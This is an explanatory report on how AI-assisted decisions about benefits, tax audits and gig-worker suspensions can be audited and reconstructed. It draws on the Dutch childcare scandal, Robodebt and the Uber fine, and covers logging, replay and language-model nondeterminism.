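# Auditing AI decisions that affect human rights

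## What does it mean for an AI decision to be auditable?

An AI decision is auditable if someone independent can later establish how the organisation reached it and whether it was lawful and fair. Public bodies and companies use AI, meaning computer systems built from past data, to make or support decisions about people, such as whose benefit claim to investigate, whom to interview, what premium to charge and which courier's account to close. Some of these systems produce a single number. Others use a large language model, which reads and writes text, or an AI agent, which is a language model with tools that let it query databases, send messages or change records.

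An employee often takes the final step in a decision that relies on an AI system. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) still counts such a decision as automated if the person bases it wholly or partly on the system's output. This broad definition is sensible because otherwise an organisation could put almost any system beyond scrutiny by having an employee click a button to approve its output.

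### A benefit application that scores 0.60

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to her city for income support. The city's software takes some facts from her application (household size, income over the past year, earlier claims, time at her address) and returns a score of 0.60. Under city policy, every application that scores above 0.56 goes to a fraud investigator, so the city sends hers to one and pays her nothing until the investigator has finished.

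The score comes from a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A program set these parameters during training. It went through several thousand old applications, each labelled "fraud found" or "no fraud found", and adjusted the parameters until the model's outputs fitted the labels reasonably well. Running the trained model on a new case, such as hers, is called inference.

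Unlike the score, the threshold of 0.56 is an official's choice, perhaps made because it yields about as many files as the investigators can handle in a month. At a threshold of 0.62, the woman would have had her money. Her score of 0.60 would mean a 60 per cent chance that she is cheating only if about six in ten past applicants with similar scores had turned out to be cheating, which someone would have to check. If she is honest, she is a false positive, meaning a person whom the system flags and a proper examination clears.

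Rotterdam investigates some of its 30,000 welfare recipients each year, and from 2017 it used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to flag suspects. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023), the model turned 315 inputs, including age, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' subjective assessments, into a score between 0 and 1. Amsterdam developed a tool called Smart Check to help staff decide which applications to investigate. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists three assessments of the tool and an end date of September 2023. *Prevention and Compliance algorithms*, from the Dutch benefits agency SVB, describes software that predicts whether someone who believes they live alone counts as living with another adult.

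### What an auditor asks at each stage

The score is one step in the decision pipeline, which runs from the data to the final action by a person or machine. In the invented case, a software firm is the provider, the city is the deployer and the woman is the affected person. Properly understood, the pipeline starts earlier, with the city's reason for wanting a model, and ends later, with the woman's chance to object.

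| Stage | What happens in the invented case | What an auditor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The city decides to look for fraud in new applications and hires the firm | What counts as fraud here, and which law permits this use? |
| Data and labels | The firm collects old applications and the investigators' findings | Whom did the city investigate in the past, and does "fraud found" include honest mistakes? |
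| Training | The firm chooses the inputs and fits the parameters | Why these inputs, and could any of them stand in for ethnicity or disability? |
| Testing | The firm tries the model on applications that it held back from training | How often does the model flag honest people, and does that rate differ between groups? |
| Deployment | The city installs version 3 and sets the threshold at 0.56 | Who approved the version and the threshold, and on what evidence? |
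| Score | The model returns 0.60 | Which version ran, on which facts, and were the facts true? |
| Human action | An investigator suspends payment | What did the investigator see and do before acting on the flag? |
| Appeal | The woman objects and a second official looks again | Could that official reverse the outcome, and did anyone correct the data? |

Some of these questions are hard to answer because the city has "fraud found" labels only for people it chose to investigate. If investigators used to concentrate on one district, the training data will contain more detected fraud from that district even if fraud is no more common there. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) faced it in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, a study of how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses tax returns to examine. They addressed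 it using data from nearly 72,000 examinations of randomly selected taxpayers, but few welfare offices would have comparable data.

Organisations often cannot say which version of a system was live on a given day. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a hypothetical bank whose assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know the model version, the instructions and settings in force at the time, and the approvals behind them. They write that in many real deployments this information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads.

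### Audit and auditability

An audit is a systematic, independent, evidence-based check of a system or decision against a stated standard. The idea is much older than AI. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), general guidance from the international standards body ISO, tells auditors to gather verifiable evidence and compare it with "audit criteria", which may come from a statute, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. In the woman's case, the criteria might be equal-treatment law and a city rule that an investigator must read the file before payment stops.

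Audits differ from looser scrutiny because they need a standard and a verdict. Organisations usually carry out impact assessments themselves, to explore what a system might do to people. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), an effective external audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) applied the same requirements to the claims that organisations make. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit. A claim becomes auditable once it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The verdict can then be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

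Auditability means the properties of a system, and of the organisation running it, that make an audit possible. For AI agents, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that an auditor must be able to answer from the evidence: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence itself is trustworthy. The paper also proves that if the record format lacks a field on which a rule depends, nobody can determine from the record whether the organisation obeyed that rule, however many other events the log contains.

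Suppose the city's software logs the score, the time, the investigator's name and the suspension, but not whether the investigator opened the file. If the woman complains that nobody read her application, the city can't check her claim from the log, however many entries it contains. The city ruled out that check when it designed the log, possibly years before she applied.

### Transparency, explanation, traceability and accountability

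Auditability is different from transparency and explainability, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation, whether or not a system is transparent or explainable, but adds that both help. Actual systems can be strong in one of these properties and weak in another.

Transparency is the availability of information about a system. The social media platform X has published much of the code that selects posts for its users, roughly 615,000 lines. Selecting posts is a far less weighty decision than stopping a benefit, but the release is a useful test of what publication achieves. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) started from the finished timeline and traced each relevant component back to its source. It found 13 dead ends, where live code depends on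 a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Readers can see, for instance, that a factor with a default of 0.75 lowers the rank of posts from accounts the user does not follow, but X may override that value in the running system. A city could similarly publish its fraud-scoring code but leave out the parameters and the threshold.

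An AI system can be partly auditable without being open to the public. The IRS keeps the details of how it selects tax returns for examination confidential, but it shared information about selection with members of a research team, who worked from about 148 million returns and 780,000 examinations. With this access, Elzayn and colleagues established that Black taxpayers were examined at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Their audit was still limited, because the confidentiality rules restricted what they could explore about the actual predictive model, and some of them worked for the IRS or the Treasury.

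An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output for a particular person. The city might write to the woman that her score was high mainly because of irregular income and a recent move. That may be correct, but no auditor can confirm it if the city has since overwritten the model and her input data. Conversely, an auditor with the stored model and the case histories could count false positives even if nobody could explain how the parameters yield 0.60.

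Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the inputs, model version, data and people that produced it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that some engineering definitions go further, including one under which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". The paper objects that the traced record contains no assessment of whether each element does so. A flawless trace could show that version 3 of the model returned 0.60 at 10:02 and that the investigator suspended payment at 10:03. Someone would still have to judge the suspension against the law and the city's rule, even though the one-minute gap looks damning.

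Accountability goes beyond auditability because it requires someone to answer for the decision and someone else who can make them do so. Cobbe and her co-authors use the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can question the actor and impose consequences. Nian and colleagues define accountability more narrowly, as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Bovens's account matters more to the affected person because it includes consequences. If an auditor proves that the city broke its own rule but no court, regulator or council can impose consequences, the decision was auditable but no one has been held accountable for it.

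### Reviewability

Cobbe and colleagues argue that much research on accountable AI focuses too narrowly on explaining models, when problems often start in the system's purpose, in a bad assumption, or in how staff use the output. They propose reviewability instead, which means designing the whole process, including its human parts, to produce records that let others assess both individual decisions and the process itself.

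The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. With some exceptions, judges examine how a decision was made rather than whether it was right. They ask whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, avoided even the appearance of bias, and did not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. A reviewer can ask most of these questions about an automated process without understanding the model's internal workings. In the invented case, the reviewer would look at which inputs the firm selected, what data it used to train the model, what the city entered for this woman, and how the investigator used the 0.60. An investigator who upholds every flag has arguably delegated the decision to the software.

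*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* divides the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and asks at each stage who may have to account to whom, and with what information. Commissioning and investigation extend the framework well beyond the usual engineering workflow, to impact assessments, purchasing contracts, audits and disclosure. Records must capture what actually happens because, as the paper stresses, daily practice tends to depart from written procedures. The paper advises against recording everything, since indiscriminate records can overwhelm a reviewer and expose the people the review is meant to protect.

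Reviewability has a weakness that comes from its origins in law. A process can be correct at every step and still produce a wrong accusation, and a court that doesn't consider whether the outcome was right may let the accusation stand. Reviewability's proponents concede that even a reviewable system may not reveal the wider context, the business model or the shift of power that came with automation. The great strength of reviewability is that it lets auditors examine the organisation, which is why auditability in this report covers the city's conduct as well as the firm's model.

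### One decision, or the pattern of decisions

An auditor of the woman's case would check her recorded income, the model version, the threshold and the investigator's steps. These could all be correct even if the system flags honest applicants from one ethnic group at three times the rate of others, and her file would not show that disparity. Equal rates across groups, in turn, would not show that a clerk had typed an extra zero in her income.

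The tax study shows that a pattern can be impossible to see in a single case. The IRS does not collect taxpayers' race, and much of the disparity arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, where selection is largely automated. Elzayn and colleagues traced the disparity in large part to the agency's choice to prioritize finding overclaimed credits. In their simulations, selecting for total underreported tax instead led to lower examination rates for Black claimants of the credit than for others. The pattern in the outcomes therefore called into question the system's purpose, the first row of the table, which inspecting one taxpayer's return would not have done.

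Claims about every decision also need more evidence than claims about one. Zhao gives the constructed example of a firm that states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. A single email without a valid prior approval contradicts the claim as the firm's written policy defines it. To support the claim, an auditor needs proof that the records include every email in the period, preferably from a log that the agent does not write. The same applies to the claim that the city's staff always follow its rule requiring an investigator to read every file before payment stops. One proven exception refutes that claim, while confirming it would take a complete list of stopped payments, say from the separate payment system, and a matching record of the investigator's review for each.

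### Internal and external audits

Who carries out an audit affects what the auditor can see and whether others should believe the result. ISO distinguishes three types of audit. In a first-party audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do it on its behalf, as when the city uses its own audit team. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation audits it, as when the city checks its software supplier. In a third-party audit, an independent body such as a certifier or regulator audits it, as when a data protection authority inspects the city.

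*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that some people would call a consultant hired by the company a "third-party" auditor, although the payment means that the audit may not count as external oversight. The paper reserves "external" for parties with no direct employment or contractual tie to the organisation. By convention, investigations by journalists and academics often do not count as audits, even though they have uncovered some of the most serious failures. It seems better to judge any investigation by its independence, the standard it applied and the evidence it had than by the investigator's job title.

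Internal auditors have better access than outsiders and can start earlier. Raji, Smart and colleagues, many of them then at Google, proposed internal audits during development in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) because a company's own auditors can examine training data and intermediate models, and can recommend abandoning a product before it harms anyone. Outsiders commonly get black-box access, which lets them only submit inputs and see outputs, and they tend to arrive after launch. However, internal auditors depend on the organisation they may have to criticise. *Outsider Oversight* cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Under ISO's guidance, internal auditors should be independent of the function they audit where practicable, which helps, but they still work for the same employer as the people they audit.

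External auditors can also overlook differences between demographic groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring these differences. It measured them in 2019, after outside researchers had published their own audit, and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white people.

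Some deployers never audit their models for bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told the newsroom that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and CNAF, a French social security agency, said that it had never audited its model for bias.

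## Why do human rights depend on being able to audit such decisions?

Neither Rotterdam nor CNAF could have told a claimant whether its model discriminated, because neither had ever tested for it. A claimant who suspected discrimination would have had a legal right but no evidence to show a judge. The argument that human rights depend on auditability starts from this lack of evidence. Courts and regulators enforce most rights after a breach and need evidence to do so. The deployer holds most of that evidence, and some breaches are visible only across thousands of decisions, so an affected person cannot detect them from her own file. If this is right, someone who faces an unauditable system has rights that she largely cannot enforce.

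### Enforcing a right takes evidence

Article 8 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to an effective remedy in national courts when someone violates their fundamental rights. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR, 1950) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR, 1966) contain similar, binding guarantees. The table lists the rights most often at stake in automated decisions. For each right, it gives what someone would have to find out in the invented case of the woman whose city withheld income support after a score of 0.60. The right to social security comes from the ICCPR's companion treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR, 1966).

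| Right | Source | What someone must find out in the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | ICCPR Article 26, ECHR Article 14 | Does the model flag honest people from one group more often, and does any input stand in for ethnicity? |
| Fair hearing | ICCPR Article 14, ECHR Article 6 | Which facts and reasons did the city rely on, and could she answer them? |
| Privacy | ICCPR Article 17, ECHR Article 8 | Which data about her did the city use, and did it need them? |
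| Social security | ICESCR Article 9 | Did she qualify for the benefit while the city was withholding it? |
| Effective remedy | ICCPR Article 2(3), ECHR Article 13 | Can whoever reviews the decision see all this and reverse the outcome? |

These treaties bind states. They reach companies indirectly, through the equality, employment and data protection laws that states pass.

Judges were ruling on the use of evidence that people had no chance to see long before AI. In *Feldbrugge v. the Netherlands* (1986), a Dutch benefits body stopped a woman's sickness allowance because its doctor considered her fit for work. The official who rejected her appeal relied on reports by two medical experts that she had no chance to read or answer. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of her right to a fair hearing. A risk score can be used in much the same way as those reports, although the parallel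 is weaker where the score only leads to an investigation and an official then decides on other evidence.

### The deployer holds the evidence

In the invented case, the woman has a letter and her own papers. The city has the log, the threshold and the investigator's notes, and the firm has the training data and the parameters. Obtaining such material takes time. Lighthouse Reports fought for over a year to get code, documents and data in some of its investigations, but people in the Netherlands normally have six weeks to object to an official decision.

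Keeping the workings of a decision system secret can itself violate human rights. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a system the Dutch state used to link data from several agencies and flag people as fraud risks. The state disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators it used. The judges could not verify how the system worked, and they held that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

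Courts can also shift the burden of proof. The European Court of Justice did this in 1989 in a case about Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer whose pay system was so opaque that employees could not tell how it set their wages. A union showed that among 157 workers, men earned on average 6.85 per cent more than women. The court held that, given figures like these, an employer with an opaque pay system has to prove that it does not discriminate. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposes a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination. A claimant could then win without seeing inside the system, so her rights would depend less on an audit. The deployer would have a greater need for an audit, because it would lose without good records. Somebody would probably still have to produce initial figures showing a disparity, as the union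 did.

### One person cannot see a pattern

If a system wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest applicants from one ethnic group and 5 per cent from another, an auditor cannot see the difference in any single file. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the auditor needs the outcomes of roughly 430 honest applicants from each group. The auditor also has to know which applicants were honest and which group each person belongs to.

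*D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007) shows that a discrimination claim can depend on statistics. Eighteen Roma pupils from Ostrava complained that officials had placed them in special schools for children with learning difficulties. Each placement followed a psychological test and a parent's consent, so the individual files looked regular. But figures collected from the city's head teachers indicated that a Roma child was about 27 times as likely as a non-Roma child to end up in a special school. A smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint in 2006, but the court's Grand Chamber accepted the statistics as enough to shift the burden of proof to the state, and found discrimination without examining the pupils' cases one by one.

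The next three cases involve automated systems, whereas Ostrava and Danfoss involved no software. In each of these three, the relevant records existed years before the people affected could use them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded money back from them. From 2013 it scored applications for the risk of inaccuracy, using a system that Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the risk classification model. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and Amnesty's researchers found that applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but didn't know why the model had scored them highly.

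The tax authority had the list of the model's inputs all along, as well as the applicants' nationality data. The Dutch data protection authority later concluded that the tax authority should have deleted the data on dual nationality as early as January 2014. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the tax authority still held the data in May 2018. An auditor with the list of inputs could therefore have reported the problem in the model's first year or so, without needing to understand how the model calculated its scores.

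Parents could see very little of this. When some of them obtained their own files in 2019, page after page was blacked out. Parliament also learned little for a long time, and its inquiry found that authorities had hidden information from it or misled it. The National Ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tax authority said it had not used the dual-nationality data in the model since October 2018 and had fully deleted them by mid-2020. The government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December, about eight years after the model went into use. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the regulator called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper".

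In some cases, nobody can reconstruct why a person was harmed. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms* describes a mother named Leysner who was caught up in the scandal for reasons nobody could explain, though one guess was that it was because she had twins.

The model caused only part of the harm. It selected people for scrutiny, and the authority then applied the benefit rules so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family the whole year's allowance. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading of the law until October 2019. An audit of the model alone would have found that it used nationality as an input, but would have missed the strict reading of the rules that ruined people.

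### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme, run from 2015 to 2019, that compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, which the software divided evenly across 26 fortnights. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits in the second half. The software would assign them A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. It would then treat A$13,000 as undeclared income, and the government would demand that the person repay benefits unless they could disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

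The calculation was simple arithmetic and involved no machine learning. The crucial record was legal advice that recipients had no access to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) established that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the legislation.

Some recipients won anyway. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level and the government did not appeal, so other recipients never heard of the ruling and the scheme continued. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that same year, and the Royal Commission later found that the departments had misled him. When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, went to the Federal Court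 in 2019, the government dropped her debt, which left little for the court to decide. In November 2019 the government finally conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato. The Federal Court said in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from about 381,000 of them.

Robodebt is a partial counterexample to the argument. A person with good payslips could prove the error in her own case without seeing any code. But she couldn't establish that the method was unlawful for everybody and that the government had reason to know it, and those facts would have stopped the scheme. Establishing them took about five years, from the first legal advice to the concession in court, and uncovering the full story required a commission with power to compel documents and testimony.

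### Uber's driver deactivations

Drivers faced similar difficulties with Uber, a private company. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives two examples of what Uber's software treated as signs of fraud: taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers on such grounds, and suspended drivers earn nothing through the platform. Drivers could also lose their accounts because of low customer ratings.

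In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Uber held the records of what its software had done, and the drivers had to ask for them. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that a Swiss group, PersonalData.io, helped them seek data about the decisions affecting their work, which eventually led to the investigation. The Dutch authority had imposed an earlier fine of €10 million in December 2023, partly because Uber had made access to personal data "unnecessarily complicated" for drivers, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*.

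The Dutch data protection authority ruled on the deactivations themselves in August 2026, six years after the complaint, and fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers, which Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts, and had not told drivers enough about these decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions at issue. The violations have since stopped.

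Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. The company told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure is relevant to the size of the fine, but it excludes temporary suspensions and covers only one of the five years.

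Uber also disputes the regulator's conclusion that software alone had permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings, saying that it never automated permanent deactivation. A trustworthy log would do much to settle the question for any one driver if it recorded who reviewed the case, when, and what that person looked at before the account closed.

In all three cases, people outside the organisation did much of the work of exposing the problem, which took roughly five years or more. Because these are only the cases that came to light, they do not show how many similar systems are still running undetected. The models in Rotterdam and France were never tested, which suggests that some deployers would not know if their own system was one of them.

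### Why the question has gained weight

Organisations now use AI in many decisions of this kind. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, describes AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) lists other public-sector uses that the committee noted, including fraud detection in the benefits system, predictive policing and live biometric identification in public places. This is good evidence that the uses are varied and serious, but it doesn't show how many there are or how fast they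 are growing.

The committee was concerned for much the same reasons. It found that AI systems are opaque and that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, both of which make harm more likely. It also warned that organisations use AI at such speed and scale that harm can happen very quickly and to huge numbers of people. A prejudiced clerk can mistreat only the people whose cases they handle, but a bad setting in a national system applies to everyone at once, as it did to 433,000 Australians. Being unaware is arguably worse than being refused an explanation, because a person who doesn't know that software played a part in the decision has no reason to ask for one.

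UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) reports a parliamentary committee's view that AI endangers the right to an effective remedy, because organisations disclose too little about how they use it and people lack good ways to challenge the results. The committee also holds that a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. It wants a dedicated AI Bill, a duty to disclose when and how AI is used if the effects may be significant, and a single statutory regulator that can impose sanctions. It also wants providers to bear more responsibility, because it says they can too easily pass liability to deployers with fewer resources and less ability to spot the risks. The government does not have to accept the committee's recommendations.

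Some campaigners think the UK has been moving in the opposite direction. Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, told the committee in November 2025 that the government's outlook and its new data legislation had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", according to Computer Weekly. Carlo opposes the legislation, and the committee itself uses milder language, asking for clearer and stronger safeguards.

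### Human decisions, bans and remedies

The objection that human decisions are opaque too is largely correct, but it is a reason to audit those decisions as well as the software. The term "decision pipeline" already covers both. An internal investigation cited in WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) revealed that Dutch tax officials had instructions to use people's nationality and appearance in judging whether they might be fraud risks. In Amsterdam, caseworkers choosing files without the city's welfare model were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men. Lighthouse Reports could describe this bias because the city had measured its old process to compare it with the new one.

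Software may even be easier to check than a human decision-maker. An auditor can rerun a stored model with one fact changed, such as the applicant's nationality, and compare the scores, whereas a caseworker asked the same hypothetical question will know that someone is watching. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions, but only if the law requires organisations to keep the data and models and let others examine them.

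Others would rather ban certain systems than audit them. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls on all governments to stop using data on nationality and ethnicity when they score people as potential crime or fraud suspects. Amnesty also wants self-learning and black-box algorithms banned from such profiling, according to Privacy Web's *Amnesty overheid doet te weinig tegen etnisch profileren door algoritmes*. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling* (2026). The Joint Committee would also prohibit some uses, including software that infers people's emotions.

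The case for bans is strong where a use would be wrong even if the system worked perfectly. An accurate emotion detector would still intrude on people's inner lives, and an audit certifying its accuracy could make it seem more acceptable than it is. But some bans cannot work without audits. *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, by Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva, proposes a ban that extends to proxies, which are neutral-looking inputs, such as a postcode, that correlate with nationality or ethnicity. Nobody can tell from the outside whether a fraud model contains a proxy, so an inspector would need the list of inputs and data on how each one relates to ethnicity.

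The objection that auditability protects nobody by itself is harder to answer, and Robodebt is the best evidence for it. A tribunal member had identified the legal flaw by March 2017, but the government kept raising debts for more than two years. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that when AI governance principles mention accountability, they often mean impact assessments, audit or oversight, and that many make no provision for remedy. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) likewise argues that measures to prevent harm need effective redress alongside them. Auditability is therefore at most a necessary condition for protection, and Robodebt suggests that a person who has kept her payslips may not always need it. It matters most where the wrong lies in a pattern or in an organisation's internal records.

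Even a successful investigation may not compensate the people affected. Andre Walter, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out that the Dutch tax authority would pay its €2.75 million fine with taxpayers' money, which would return to the general budget that funds it. The fine against Uber, if it survives the appeal, will not compensate the drivers either. PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them.

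## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

A record that could settle a dispute like the one over Uber's deactivations has to contain enough for an outsider to reconstruct the decision years later, without help from the people who made it. Most of its contents are ordinary facts that are easy to write down at the time but often impossible to recover afterwards.

### The record for one benefit decision

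The table shows a record that an auditor could use to reconstruct the city's decision to suspend the woman's payment. For each field, the last column gives a question that the auditor could not answer without it.

| Field | Entry in the invented case | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Application 7731, log entry 48,212 | Which entries concern this woman, and has someone removed one from the series? |
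| Time of the score | 3 March, 10:02 | Which rules and settings applied at that moment? |
| Input values | Household of 3, income 14,200, 1 earlier claim, 5 months at her address | Were the facts about her true? |
| Source of each value | Income from the tax register, read on 2 March; the rest from her form | Where did an error come from, and who else needs to correct it? |
| Preparation code | Release 2.4 | Did the software turn her answers into the right numbers for the model? |
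| Model version | Version 3, with a fingerprint of the file | Does the model that the city approved give this score? |
| Output | 0.60 | Did her score call for a referral under the city's policy? |
| Threshold | 0.56, approved by the head of benefits on 9 January | Did the software apply the threshold that an official had authorised? |
| What the investigator saw | The flag, the score and 2 pages of an 11-page file | Did the investigator see the facts in her favour? |
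| What the investigator did | Suspended payment at 10:03, giving the reason "high risk score" | Did a person decide, and on what grounds? |
| Notice | Full text of the letter of 3 March | Could she understand the decision and object in time? |
| Later events | Objection on 20 March, payment restored on 2 May | Was she a false positive, and how long did she go without money? |

The log has to record the input values that the model received. If it only points to the tax register, and the tax office later corrects a person's income, an auditor will find the corrected income next to a score that the model calculated from the wrong one, and the evidence of the error will be gone. Later events belong in new entries that refer to the original entry, so that nobody has a reason to edit it.

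Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, surveyed more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions. None of them covered the model's output, the rules applied to it, the links between systems and the human oversight in a single record. Solozobov's alternative, the Decision Event Schema, is a template with ten compulsory fields:

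- the version of the template
- the decision's identifier
- the type of decision
- the kind of logic used (a model, rules, a person or a mixture)
- the output
- whether a person overrode it
- the time
- a sequence number
- values that reveal tampering
- the level of detail of the record

This list omits the input values, the model version and the threshold, so a city could fill in every compulsory field and still be unable to reconstruct the woman's case. The template's two higher levels of detail include more information, and Solozobov recommends at least the middle level for high-risk systems. For a decision that stops someone's income, the highest level seems the right default.

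### Running the decision again

With a full record, an auditor can replay the decision by running the stored inputs through the archived model and checking that it returns 0.60. A match is good evidence that the record, the code and the model belong together. The auditor can then also rely on reruns with one fact changed.

A mismatch can have innocent causes. The provider may have updated the model without telling the city, which can happen when the model runs on the provider's servers and the city knows it only by a product name. The city may also have lost the old release of the preparation code, which might have rounded five months down to zero years where the current release enters 0.42. The same form would then produce a different input. Some systems use random numbers, which a computer normally generates with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. An auditor who has the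 seed and the formula can regenerate the sequence, but without the seed the replay may produce a different result.

Replaying a language model's decision is harder. The model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text every time.

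In practice, a model often returns different texts for the same request, even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download. The researchers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they began to differ: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

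The differences come from rounding. Computers store the numbers in these models with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

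A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the text may then differ too. The lab found that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same results, which counts against the common explanation that the differences come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

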